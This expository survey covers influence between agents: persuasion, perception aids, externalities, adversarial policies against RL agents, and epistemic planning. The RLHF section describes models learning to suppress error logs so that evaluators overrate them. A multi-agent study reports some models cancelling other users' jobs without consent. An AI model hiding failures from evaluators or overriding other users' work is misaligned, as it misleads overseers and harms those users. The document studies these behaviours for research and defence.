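The experiment varied the human's reliability and the assistant's knowledge, and ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect making the choice itself, even though it saw its attribute for only two of them. When the human was more reliable, hiding too many products lowered the payoff. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant knew more. These results come from one game with a simulated human, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future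 work.

### What a human who knows the policy can infer

If an assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions from a list of software versions, and the human knows this, the human can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible. The full list did not show this. The removal looks like a loss of information only to a human who does not know how the assistant chose what to remove.

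Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy has the same effects on the state and reward but gives a human who knows the policy a more informative observation. Removing incompatible versions doesn't count as interference under this definition, although it does when each action is judged separately. Every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this second sense. If a more informative policy exists, the assistant can switch to it without lowering the reward, because the human can garble the extra information and act as before.

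The second definition also covers ordinary physical actions. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, it can show the human this by trying the handle, which doesn't change the door. Not trying the handle can therefore count as interference. The manual is still an exception to the general result, because a human who makes mistakes may be unable to ignore the extra detail.

A human who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works can also stay calibrated, meaning that events the human considers 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time. Suppose A covers the lamp 80 per cent of the time when the parcel is on the left and 20 per cent of the time when it is on the right. When the lamp is dark, the parcel is then on the left with probability 0.8. If B knows this, it goes left whenever the lamp is dark and earns 9 on average, 1 less than if the lamp were never covered.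 If B wrongly believes that A covers the lamp at random, it guesses when the lamp is dark and earns 7.5 on average.

The same reasoning applies if the assistant changes its policy by a rule the human knows, or if the human has only calibrated probabilities for the assistant's possible policies. Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception" because the human in these cases is less certain but not misled.

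### Persuading someone who knows the scheme

A can steer B even when their goals differ and B knows exactly what A is doing. Economists call this information design or Bayesian persuasion, and Kamenica and Gentzkow set out the theory in 2011. In it, a sender wants a receiver to take a particular action. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) explains that the sender controls the information the receiver gets instead of offering money, which would be outcome-level influence.

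In the standard example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case and chooses how to investigate, but must report the result honestly.

The prosecutor's best investigation always gives the result "guilty" if the defendant is guilty, and gives it with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. Then

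Pr(result "guilty") = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Pr(defendant guilty | result "guilty") = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

so the judge convicts whenever the result is "guilty".

| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |

The judge convicts twice as many defendants as are guilty. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) points out that this happens even though the judge knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. The judge has no false beliefs, since half the defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty. But the judge is right no more often than without an investigation, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information.

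The prosecutor's influence is limited because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief beforehand. Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility, and here it holds because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that some signal can produce each set of beliefs that satisfies this condition, so there is no other restriction. Every conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so the judge can convict at most 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, of defendants. If the judge required a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 33 per cent.

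*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a general test for whether the sender gains from persuasion, using a graph of the sender's payoff for each belief the receiver might hold. By mixing signals, the sender can reach any point on a straight line between two points on this graph. The sender gains if such a line passes above the graph at the receiver's starting belief. In the trial, this happens whenever the starting probability of guilt is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the judge convicts without any investigation, and the prosecutor cannot do better.

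The calculation depends on the prosecutor committing to the investigation in advance. A prosecutor who could choose what to report afterwards would always report "guilty", and the judge would learn nothing from the report. The calculation also assumes that the prosecutor knows the judge's starting belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops that assumption. Its sender sees only how other people acted on information from an unknown source, works out which starting beliefs could explain their actions, and chooses the signal that does best in the worst case. In the trial example, the worst case is the lowest starting probability of guilt consistent with those actions.

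### Correcting a misperception

Unlike the judge, who draws the right conclusion from every result, people often misjudge what they see. An agent that knows how they misjudge can choose observations that compensate. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) built an assistant that does this. It estimates the state from the true observations, predicts what the user would believe after seeing each observation it could show, and shows the one that should bring the user's belief closest to its own estimate.

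To make these predictions, the assistant needs a model of how the user interprets observations. After each attempt at a task, it finds out what the user was trying to do, then looks for the beliefs that would have made the user's actions reasonable. It does not need to know the user's goal while it is helping, because it tries to make the user's beliefs accurate rather than to prompt a particular action.

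One test used a video game in which the player has to keep a spacecraft level as it lands. Players tended to land at an unsafe angle, and Reddy and colleagues suspected that the players underestimated small tilts. The assistant could change only an on-screen line that showed the tilt, and it learned to exaggerate the angle by a different amount for each player. The twelve participants kept the craft significantly more level with the altered line than with the accurate one.

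The altered line is a less accurate reading, but it probably lets players form a more accurate belief. It would not count as observation interference if each true angle still had its own angle on the screen, because a player who knew the rule could recover the true angle. The same is true of a lamp rewired to point to the empty bay. The two cases differ in how the observer interprets the signal, so the difference can't be found by comparing the signals alone.

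The same participants drove a simulated car with a video feed that repeatedly froze. They stayed on the road much better when the assistant replaced the frozen picture with a prediction of the current one. The assistant did not change how the vehicle responded to the controls in either game, so the improvement must have come from the players' choices. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure what the players believed, and that some other feature of the assistance may have helped. They did measure the beliefs of simulated users finding their way through a house. The assistant made those beliefs more accurate and raised the share of users who reached their destination from 73 to 100 per cent.

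### Confusing an opponent

An adversary can exploit another agent's errors of interpretation. Earlier researchers had fooled trained software agents by editing the images those agents received, but an attacker cannot do this in most real settings. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied attackers that could change what a victim saw only by moving in the same environment.

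Gleave and colleagues attacked neural networks that controlled simulated robots. Other researchers had trained these networks by having them play against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, with less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner had. The blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The runner lost 86 per cent of games to this blocker, compared with 47 per cent against a normal one.

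To find out why, they replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. This "masked" runner could not see the blocker move, but the game was otherwise the same.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The masked runner, which could not see the adversary, won 99 per cent of its games against the same adversarial policy. It would still have lost if the adversary had won by getting in the way, so the ordinary runner lost because of how it responded to what it saw. Masking was a handicap against the normal blocker, so ignoring opponents does not help in general.

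The blockers' strange behaviour alone does not explain the result either. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so the runner could cope with unusual opponents unless they had been trained to exploit its weaknesses.

The runner's losses were also much worse than any the prosecutor can inflict on the judge. The judge understands how the investigation works and is right at least as often as without one. The runner would have done far better with no information about the adversary, because its network responds to observations without inferring what they imply.

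Training the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from about 87 to about 10 per cent. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that won at least as often as the old one by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The retraining had apparently made the runner harder to confuse, and the new adversary relied instead on physical contact, which is outcome-level influence.

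*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) reports an experiment in which physical contact between the agents was impossible. A simulated robot carried boxes to a cart on one side of a road while a simulated human moved around on the other side, and neither could cross. The human's position had no bearing on the task, yet some adversarial humans could stop the robot by loitering near the edge of the map. The robot's average score fell by up to 126 per cent, to below zero. Poor perception could not be the cause, because the robot received the exact position of everything in its environment. Some of these adversaries also worked against robots they had not trained against.

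The robots had trained with a human who took random steps and covered little of the area. When Lim and Soh instead trained them with a human who walked further in each direction, the adversaries no longer had a visible effect. The weakness may therefore have come largely from gaps in training, though Lim and Soh note that covering every situation may be impossible in a more complex environment.

Later work has varied what the attacker can see and do. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker still acts only through its own moves, but it also sees the victim's observations. The method identifies critical moments, when a poor action by the victim does disproportionate damage, and adjusts the attacker's reward accordingly. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker again changes observations directly,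 this time those of a team of agents. One attack exploits the fact that teammates usually see related things by making their observations disagree. Another works even if the attacker cannot read the observations it changes.

It is harder to tell whether attacks on teams work through perception. In an earlier method, the attacker took over one member of a team and used it to influence the others. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the team may have failed just because it had lost a member. In its experiments, making one member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate severely. A fair test would need a comparison like the masked runner, in which the other members cannot see the one the attacker controls.

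### Training on what evaluators can see

An agent can also learn to manage how its behaviour appears to others without being designed to. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and the model learns to produce what they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when these people see only part of what the model has done.

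In their analysis, an evaluator who sees an incomplete record forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the record by its expected value under that belief. The training method treats these judgements as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough feedback, it therefore favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best one.

They measure the difference with two quantities. The overestimation error is the average amount by which behaviour looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the average amount by which it looks worse. For any policy,

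apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

Suppose no policy both looks best and is truly best. Switching from the truly best policy to the one that looks best then raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. By the equation, the overestimation error must rise, the underestimation error must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in overestimation error deceptive inflation. They call a fall in underestimation error overjustification, because the model gives up real value to make its good behaviour visible. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record.

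Both can occur in one of their examples. A model installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The model can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6. If the evaluator's log shows only the driver, either the model stopped there or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

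| What the model does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| **CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%** | | |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA with full logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| **CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%** | | |
| Stops | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with full logging | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

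In the upper half of the table, the model learns to hide errors because a missing error message looks better to the evaluator than a visible failure. The evaluator overestimates this policy by 1.5. If the evaluator's suspicion exceeded five-sixths, full logging would look best and the model would not learn to hide errors. Lang and colleagues trained a model on simulated feedback and found that its behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

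When CUDA is very unlikely to work, the model should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious evaluator would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the model learns to try installing CUDA anyway, just to show that it is hiding nothing. Making the evaluator suspicious is therefore not a reliable remedy on its own.

The assistant on the remote machine turned logging on because the human used the log to decide whether to run an experiment, and the two shared the result. Here, training rewards the model according to the evaluator's opinion of the record, so the model can gain by improving the record instead of the work. The two cases also differ in what the human knows. If the evaluator knew the model's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average, much as a human who knows an assistant's policy stays calibrated. Lang and colleagues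 consider this assumption about the evaluator unrealistic.

A more practical approach is to include the evaluator's limited view in the training method. In three of four small tests, the model then learned the best policy where ordinary training had failed. The exception was the case in the upper half of the table, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the model was suppressing errors. No amount of feedback based on that log can show how much the evaluator would dislike the suppression, so fixing this requires better observations or further assumptions about what the evaluator wants. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) proposes giving a separate monitor the full record of the agent's behaviour and what the evaluator saw, and penalising the agent when a verifier confirms the monitor's claim of deception.

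## When does an action change how well another agent's goals are met?

Outcome-level influence can hurt B even when B sees everything clearly and makes no mistakes.

### Three routes to B's payoff

A can change B's payoff directly in three ways:

- It can change what a result is worth to B, for example by delivering a duplicate parcel first.
- It can change the resources B works with, for example by damaging the contents of the box.
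- It can change which actions are open to B, for example by taking the only rowboat.

In the game, the first route works through B's reward function. The other two work through the transition function, because B stays where it is when A blocks its action.

Sending another undamaged box makes up for the damaged one but not for the duplicate, because the customer still wants only one box.

Contests for relative position work like the duplicate. The textbook chapter *Externalities* describes two students whose teacher grades them by rank. Suppose the top rank is worth 1, a tie is worth 0.5 to each student, and working hard subtracts 0.2. If neither works hard, each gets 0.5. If one then starts to work hard, that student gets 0.8 and the other gets 0, although the other's work is as good as before. Both therefore work hard, and each ends up with 0.3.

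Blocking an action lowers B's payoff only if B needed that action. Suppose A parks a forklift in front of the right bay. If the parcel is on the left, B collects it and earns 10 as usual. If it is on the right, B earns nothing, even though the lamp shows B where the parcel is. The average loss is 5, the same as for the covered lamp, but a telephone call would not reduce it.

### Counting the moves that remain

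*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much some agents restrict the movements of others. It models people and robots as agents on a grid. In each time step, an agent can stay where it is or move one to four squares in any of four directions, which gives it 17 possible moves. A move is feasible if it does not cause a collision.

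For A's effect on B, the measure is

reduction = (n₀ − n) / n₀

where n is the number of moves open to B given what everyone does, and n₀ is the number that would be open if A had done what people expect of it. In their examples, the expected behaviour is to stay still. The reduction is 1 if A leaves B no moves at all and 0 if A makes no difference. It is negative if A's action opens up moves for B.

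An earlier version of the measure compared one agent at a time, and this can miss an obvious effect. In one example, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one of the pedestrians both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each has a score of 0. George and colleagues therefore also compare what happens when a whole group stays still, and distinguish three kinds of influence:

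- In solo influence, an agent restricts B by itself.
- In coupled influence, no member of a group restricts B alone, but the group does. The robot and the first pedestrian have this influence on the second.
- In mediated influence, an agent has no effect alone but adds to the effect of others. In an example with three agents moving towards each other, the first removes one of the second's moves and the third removes none, but together they remove two.

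"Mediated" here does not mean that the influence passes through a later choice, because the agents all move in the same time step and none chooses in response to another.

The robot restricts three of the seven pedestrians according to the one-at-a-time comparison, and all seven according to the group comparison. The definition of influence has the same weakness as the one-at-a-time comparison, because it is based on what would have changed if A alone had acted differently. It gives the right answer here only if A stands for the robot and the pedestrian together.

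The measure counts moves regardless of their value. The forklift removes one of B's two options, so the reduction is 0.5 whether or not the parcel is behind the forklift. George and colleagues recommend using the measure to search large traffic datasets for cases that deserve closer study. They note that their simulated agents did not adapt to each other, which limits what the results show about real streets.

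### Externalities

Economists call many outcome-level influences externalities. Buchanan and Stubblebine (2006, first published in 1962), in *Externality*, complained that the literature offered few rigorous definitions, and gave one based on a person's utility, the economist's term for payoff. With A as the acting party and B as the affected party, an externality is present when

U_B = U_B(X₁, …, Xₘ, Y)

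where X₁ to Xₘ are activities that B controls and Y is an activity that A controls. The X's correspond to B's course of action, so the definition also asks whether A's activity matters to B when B's own conduct stays the same.

Some externalities are not worth correcting. Buchanan and Stubblebine call an externality Pareto-relevant if A's activity could change in a way that makes B better off without making A worse off, after counting any payment B makes to A for the change.

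Take a steelworks whose smoke dirties a neighbouring laundry's linen, an example from Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*. Suppose the steelworks can cut its smoke by up to four units, at these costs:

| Unit of smoke removed | Cost to the steelworks | Gain to the laundry |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 9 |
| Second | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 3 |

The laundry can pay the steelworks 5 for each of the first two units of smoke it cuts, and both firms gain. Cutting a third unit would cost the steelworks 6 but is worth only 5 to the laundry, so no payment would satisfy both. The remaining smoke still costs the laundry 8, but that harm is Pareto-irrelevant. Benefits can also be Pareto-irrelevant. The economics blog Knowledge Problem gives the example of a neighbour who enjoys someone's front garden and would pay 20 dollars for more flowers. If the gardener would not plant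 more for that price, the payment would only move money from one person to the other.

The economist Arthur Pigou recommended taxing activities that harm third parties. Buchanan and Stubblebine replied that an externality alone does not justify intervention. Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities*, traces this position to Buchanan's belief that people are willing to pay for the effects they have on others. The economist Richard Musgrave thought this unrealistic because governments everywhere have to make taxes compulsory.

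Bargaining also has a cost. Removing two units of smoke produces a net gain of 10, so if negotiating the agreement costs 12, the firms do better not to remove them. Dahlman concludes that nobody can prove by theory alone that a market has failed, because the proof has to assume that a government could solve the problem more cheaply. He counts finding out whom to deal with as one of the costs of bargaining. If the laundry blames its own boiler for the soot, it will never approach the steelworks, however much both could gain.

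Economists usually don't count effects that work through prices as externalities. An oil refinery creates an externality if it pollutes a river and reduces a fishery's catch, but not if it affects the fishery only through the price of oil. *Externalities* gives the example of students choosing between law and economics. Each new economist lowers the pay of the others, but in a competitive market employers gain exactly what those economists lose, so the total is unchanged.

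For B, however, a lower income is a loss whatever its cause. A price effect therefore still counts as outcome-level influence, though it is mediated by the choices of buyers and sellers. Economists leave it out because it doesn't waste anything, but a definition of harm to B would have to include it.

### What B's goal is about

Whether an action changes B's payoff depends on what B's goal is about. A goal can concern B's percepts (what reaches its senses) or the world that produces them. Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the difference with an AI system whose designers want it to put an apricot on a plate. The system receives video from a camera. When a human observer sees an apricot on the plate, they press a button that sends the system a reward signal.

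Suppose there is an apricot on the plate and the observer is pressing the button. B may want the signal, or it may want the apricot to be there:

| A's action | Payoff if B wants the signal | Payoff if B wants the apricot |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts the button's wire | 0 | 1 |
| Swaps the apricot for a perfect fake | 1 | 0 |
| Eats the apricot in front of everyone | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the wire is perceptual influence if B wants the apricot, but outcome-level influence if B wants the signal. The perfect fake harms B only if B wants the apricot, and in that case B cannot see the harm. An agent whose payoff depends only on its own percepts and actions can never suffer unseen harm, because any change in its payoff must come from a change in what it perceives.

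Arbital focuses mainly on what B itself might do. The designers meant the apricot to be the only way to get the signal, but a more capable system could fool the observer with fake apricots, take control of the button or alter the connection between the button and its own input. Only a system that wants the signal rather than an apricot has a reason to do any of these.

The two goals can be hard to tell apart in training. In Arbital's toy version of the problem, the agent can at first take only a narrow range of actions, and within that range the reward always matches the real goal. An agent that wants the signal therefore behaves exactly like one that wants the apricot. They behave differently only when they gain new actions that produce the reward more easily.

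A choice made in advance would show whether B wants the reward signal or the apricot itself. If someone offers to give B a perfect fake apricot tomorrow instead of a real one, and adds a small bonus to the reward signal, B will accept if it wants the signal. If it wants the apricot, it will refuse, even though it knows it couldn't tell the difference.

### Harm that nobody experiences

Philosophers disagree about whether something can harm people who never discover it. In his essay "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel describes a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. Nagel considers the betrayal a misfortune for the man even though he never finds out. He argues that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, and he rejects the view that betrayal is bad only because discovering it makes people unhappy.

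People who believe that only experience counts can explain the unhappiness differently. They can say that a man who discovers the betrayal is unhappy because he loses his friends and may find it harder to trust anyone else. They can also agree that the friends acted wrongly, since an action can be wrong without harming anyone.

Shelly Kagan argued in "Me and My Life" (1994) that something can make a person better or worse off only if it changes the person's body or mind, and an undiscovered betrayal changes neither. If facts outside a person's experience did count, it would be hard to say which ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a seriously ill stranger and hoping that the stranger recovers. If the stranger recovers but the person who hoped for it never finds out, it is hard to believe that the recovery has made that person's life better.

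Nagel's defenders can reply that the stranger's health is not part of the other person's life, while a man's friendships are part of his. Nagel also rejects the idea that a misfortune has to show up in someone's condition at the time. He imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the state of a contented infant. The injured man is not unhappy, but most people would say something terrible has happened to him, because they compare his condition with the life he could have had.

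The injury does not settle the dispute because it also deprives the man of better experiences, which even people who think only experiences matter can count as a loss. The betrayal is the harder case because it takes away no experience. But payoff measures how well a goal is met, and a man who wants loyal friends does not get what he wants if his friends despise him. In that sense Nagel is right that the man loses something, though whether losing it makes him worse off is still disputed.

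### One agent each, or one for everyone

An agent can make others worse off by using a resource they share. In a traffic example from *Externalities*, the train always takes 40 minutes, while driving takes longer the more people drive. Commuters switch to cars until driving also takes 40 minutes. At that point, 40 per cent drive and nobody saves any time. Commuters would save the most time in total if only 20 per cent drove, but drivers have no reason to consider the delay they cause others.

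Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether AI agents have similar problems when each works for a different person. They used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens, the units of text a model produces, but the budget is 100 million.
- Four programmers each want to merge a correction into shared code before a deadline, but there is not enough testing capacity for all of them.
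- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient a new time.
- Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a particular request.

Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, one agent serving everyone, with a team in which each person has an agent and the agents can message each other. The scores below are for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the first two settings, the scores are the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment.

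| Setting | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, coordinators met the particular request about twice as often as teams. Teams that could not exchange messages rarely met it. In the budget setting, these teams achieved 7 per cent of the best result with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

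The coordinator differs from a team in that it serves everyone and reads everyone's requests. The clinic results help to separate the effects of these two differences. When patients' information arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 team often failed to book an urgent patient in time. In 80 per cent of those failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57 per cent the agent handling the case had them when it last acted. Missing information therefore cannot explain most of that team's failures. It mattered more for the Sonnet 5 team, in which at least one agent had all the facts in only 47 per cent of such cases.

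Information was a clearer problem in the group orders. The particular request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but often had not reached that agent when it ordered. Teams met the request in 56 to 68 per cent of cases when the agent had received it in time, and in 19 to 36 per cent when it had not. In most teams, at least one agent also made a change to the order that conflicted with the request.

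In the budget setting, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Lower scores in larger teams were also associated with agents using tokens on jobs they never finished, which left fewer tokens for others.

Some models did better for the group by harming individual users. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The score adds up the value of everyone's jobs, so it rises when an agent stops a minor job to make room for an important one. By Buchanan and Stubblebine's test, stopping the minor job would be an improvement only if its user received something in return.

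Different remedies worked in different settings. In the budget setting, adding an agent to lead the team raised scores at every team size. In the clinic, the best set of instructions told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised the team's success rate to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, both higher than their coordinators' rates. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases but blocked an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, the request was then met in 73.1 per cent of cases, compared with 45.5 per cent when they reran the same cases without the block.

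The scenarios were designed to make requests conflict, so the results do not show how often such problems arise in everyday use. They do show that separate agents don't have to do worse, since clear instructions were enough to close the gap in the clinic.

### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

A more general remedy is to make other agents' payoffs part of the acting agent's own reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this for an agent that finishes its task before others begin theirs. During the task, the agent's reward is α₁ · r₁, where r₁ is its ordinary reward. On the last step it becomes

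α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves behind, and V(s′) is the total reward someone else can expect from that state. The agent may not know whose goals matter or what they are, so it averages over several possible functions V, each with probability P(V). The discount factor γ determines how much less a later reward counts. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, it cares only about its own reward.

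When the agents act at the same time, the acting agent instead gets a share of the others' expected rewards at each step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a simulated workshop where two agents each have to build a box. Both need the only key to the factory. With α₁ set to 1, the first agent learned three different policies, depending on α₂:

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
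|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it is worthwhile if α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the other agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the first agent does this only if it values the other's reward more than its own. A little consideration therefore brings almost all the benefit here, and more only shifts the loss from the other agent to the first.

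Caring about one agent can also harm another. In a second example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. If the first agent gives the second a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, it builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also consider a version that penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than at the start but does not reward it for making them better off. In one example, agents take turns playing with a doll. Under the ordinary version, the agent moves the doll closer to most of the others, but under this more cautious one it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would put one agent at a disadvantage.

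Under this method, an agent that expects a penalty on its last step may avoid finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step has a cost, later rewards count in full and the agent is always able to finish. Different agents' rewards may also be on different scales, so a coefficient of 1 does not necessarily give them equal weight.

The more basic objection is that the formula requires knowing what others want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn this from observation, simulation or surveys, but they acknowledge that they have not worked out how to obtain realistic values. If the values are wrong, the agent may harm others while calculating that it is helping them.

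*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) gives a partial answer with an agent that estimates another agent's payoff by working out what its own reward would be if the two swapped places. This works only as far as the two want the same things. For example, an agent that does not mind people walking through gardens would conclude that the garden's owner does not mind either.

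They also suggest combining their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. This would help with the garden, because the owner might put up a sign or chase people away, but not with the apricot if the signal and the apricot always go together, because both versions of B would then behave identically. An agent that learned B's goal from this behaviour could not tell whether swapping in a perfect fake harmed B.

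## What follows when an agent changes something another agent cannot observe?

If A changes something and B's observations do not register it, there are three ways it can turn out for B:

- The change surfaces later. B opens the sealed box and finds the damage.
- The change stays hidden but matters. B delivers the box unopened, and someone else deducts the loss from B's account.
- The change never matters. A moves the crate, and no errand ever takes B into the locked room.

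All three can arise in a single task. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, describe a robot and a human who sort coloured cubes from two tables into two boxes. Cubes from different tables must go into different boxes. While the human fetches a white cube from the far table, the robot puts a red cube from the near table into box 1. The human returns and immediately sees one part of the change, that the red cube has left the table. If the boxes are opaque, the human cannot see which one holds the red cube, but needs to know because the white cube must go into the other. The human may also have false beliefs that do not affect the task, and the planning program does not try to correct those.

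The program tracks what the human could think happened. To the human, the red cube might still be on the table, or it might be in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. When the human returns, they can rule out the table and the hand by looking. To settle which box holds the cube, the robot can report that box 2 is empty or wait for the human to ask. If it still has a yellow cube from the near table, it can put that cube into box 1 while the human watches, which shows where the red one went.

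Whether a false belief is harmless depends on the task, so A cannot know that a hidden change will never matter without knowing everything B will do.

### How a true belief becomes false

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) gives the example of A eating the chocolate cake in the fridge. B, unaware of this, still expects to have some after dinner. B has received no signal, so its belief has not changed, but the belief was true and is now false. The paper counts a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so B has lost knowledge.

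B is worse off here than with the covered lamp. When the lamp is dark, B knows it is missing something and can telephone to ask, but B has no reason to ask about the cake.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, distinguish ontic actions, which change the world, from epistemic actions, which only change beliefs. A purely ontic action gives the agent no feedback, but an agent that knows it has taken the action can still predict the result. If b(s) is its probability for state s before action a, its probability for state s′ afterwards is

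b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · p(s′ | s, a)

A can therefore believe that the cake is gone without looking in the fridge, but B cannot infer this because it does not know that A did anything.

Stable beliefs in B are therefore poor evidence that A has left B alone. Klassen and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to reward a robot for keeping a human's belief stable, and point out that this may be undesirable if the world is changing. For example, a robot that secretly ate the cake would earn the full reward, because the human's belief about the cake would stay the same.

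### Who saw the box being opened

Epistemic planning is a branch of automated planning that deals with what agents believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015), in *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, sort agents by how much they notice of a particular action:

- A full observer knows that the action has happened and what its result was.
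- A partial observer knows that someone has looked at something or announced something, but not what they saw or said.
- An oblivious agent does not know that anything has happened.

For actions that change the world, such as opening a box, their language allows only full observers and oblivious agents.

In their main example, three agents are in a room with a locked box that contains a coin. The coin is heads up, but at first nobody knows which side is up, and everybody knows that nobody knows. One agent, the key-holder, opens the box and then peeks inside while another, the watcher, looks at the box and the third, the bystander, looks away.

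| | Key-holder believes | Watcher believes | Bystander believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After the opening** | The box is open, and nobody knows which side is up | The box is open, and nobody knows which side is up | The box is closed, and nobody knows which side is up |
| **After the peek** | The coin is heads up | The key-holder knows which side is up, but the watcher does not | The box is closed, and nobody knows which side is up |

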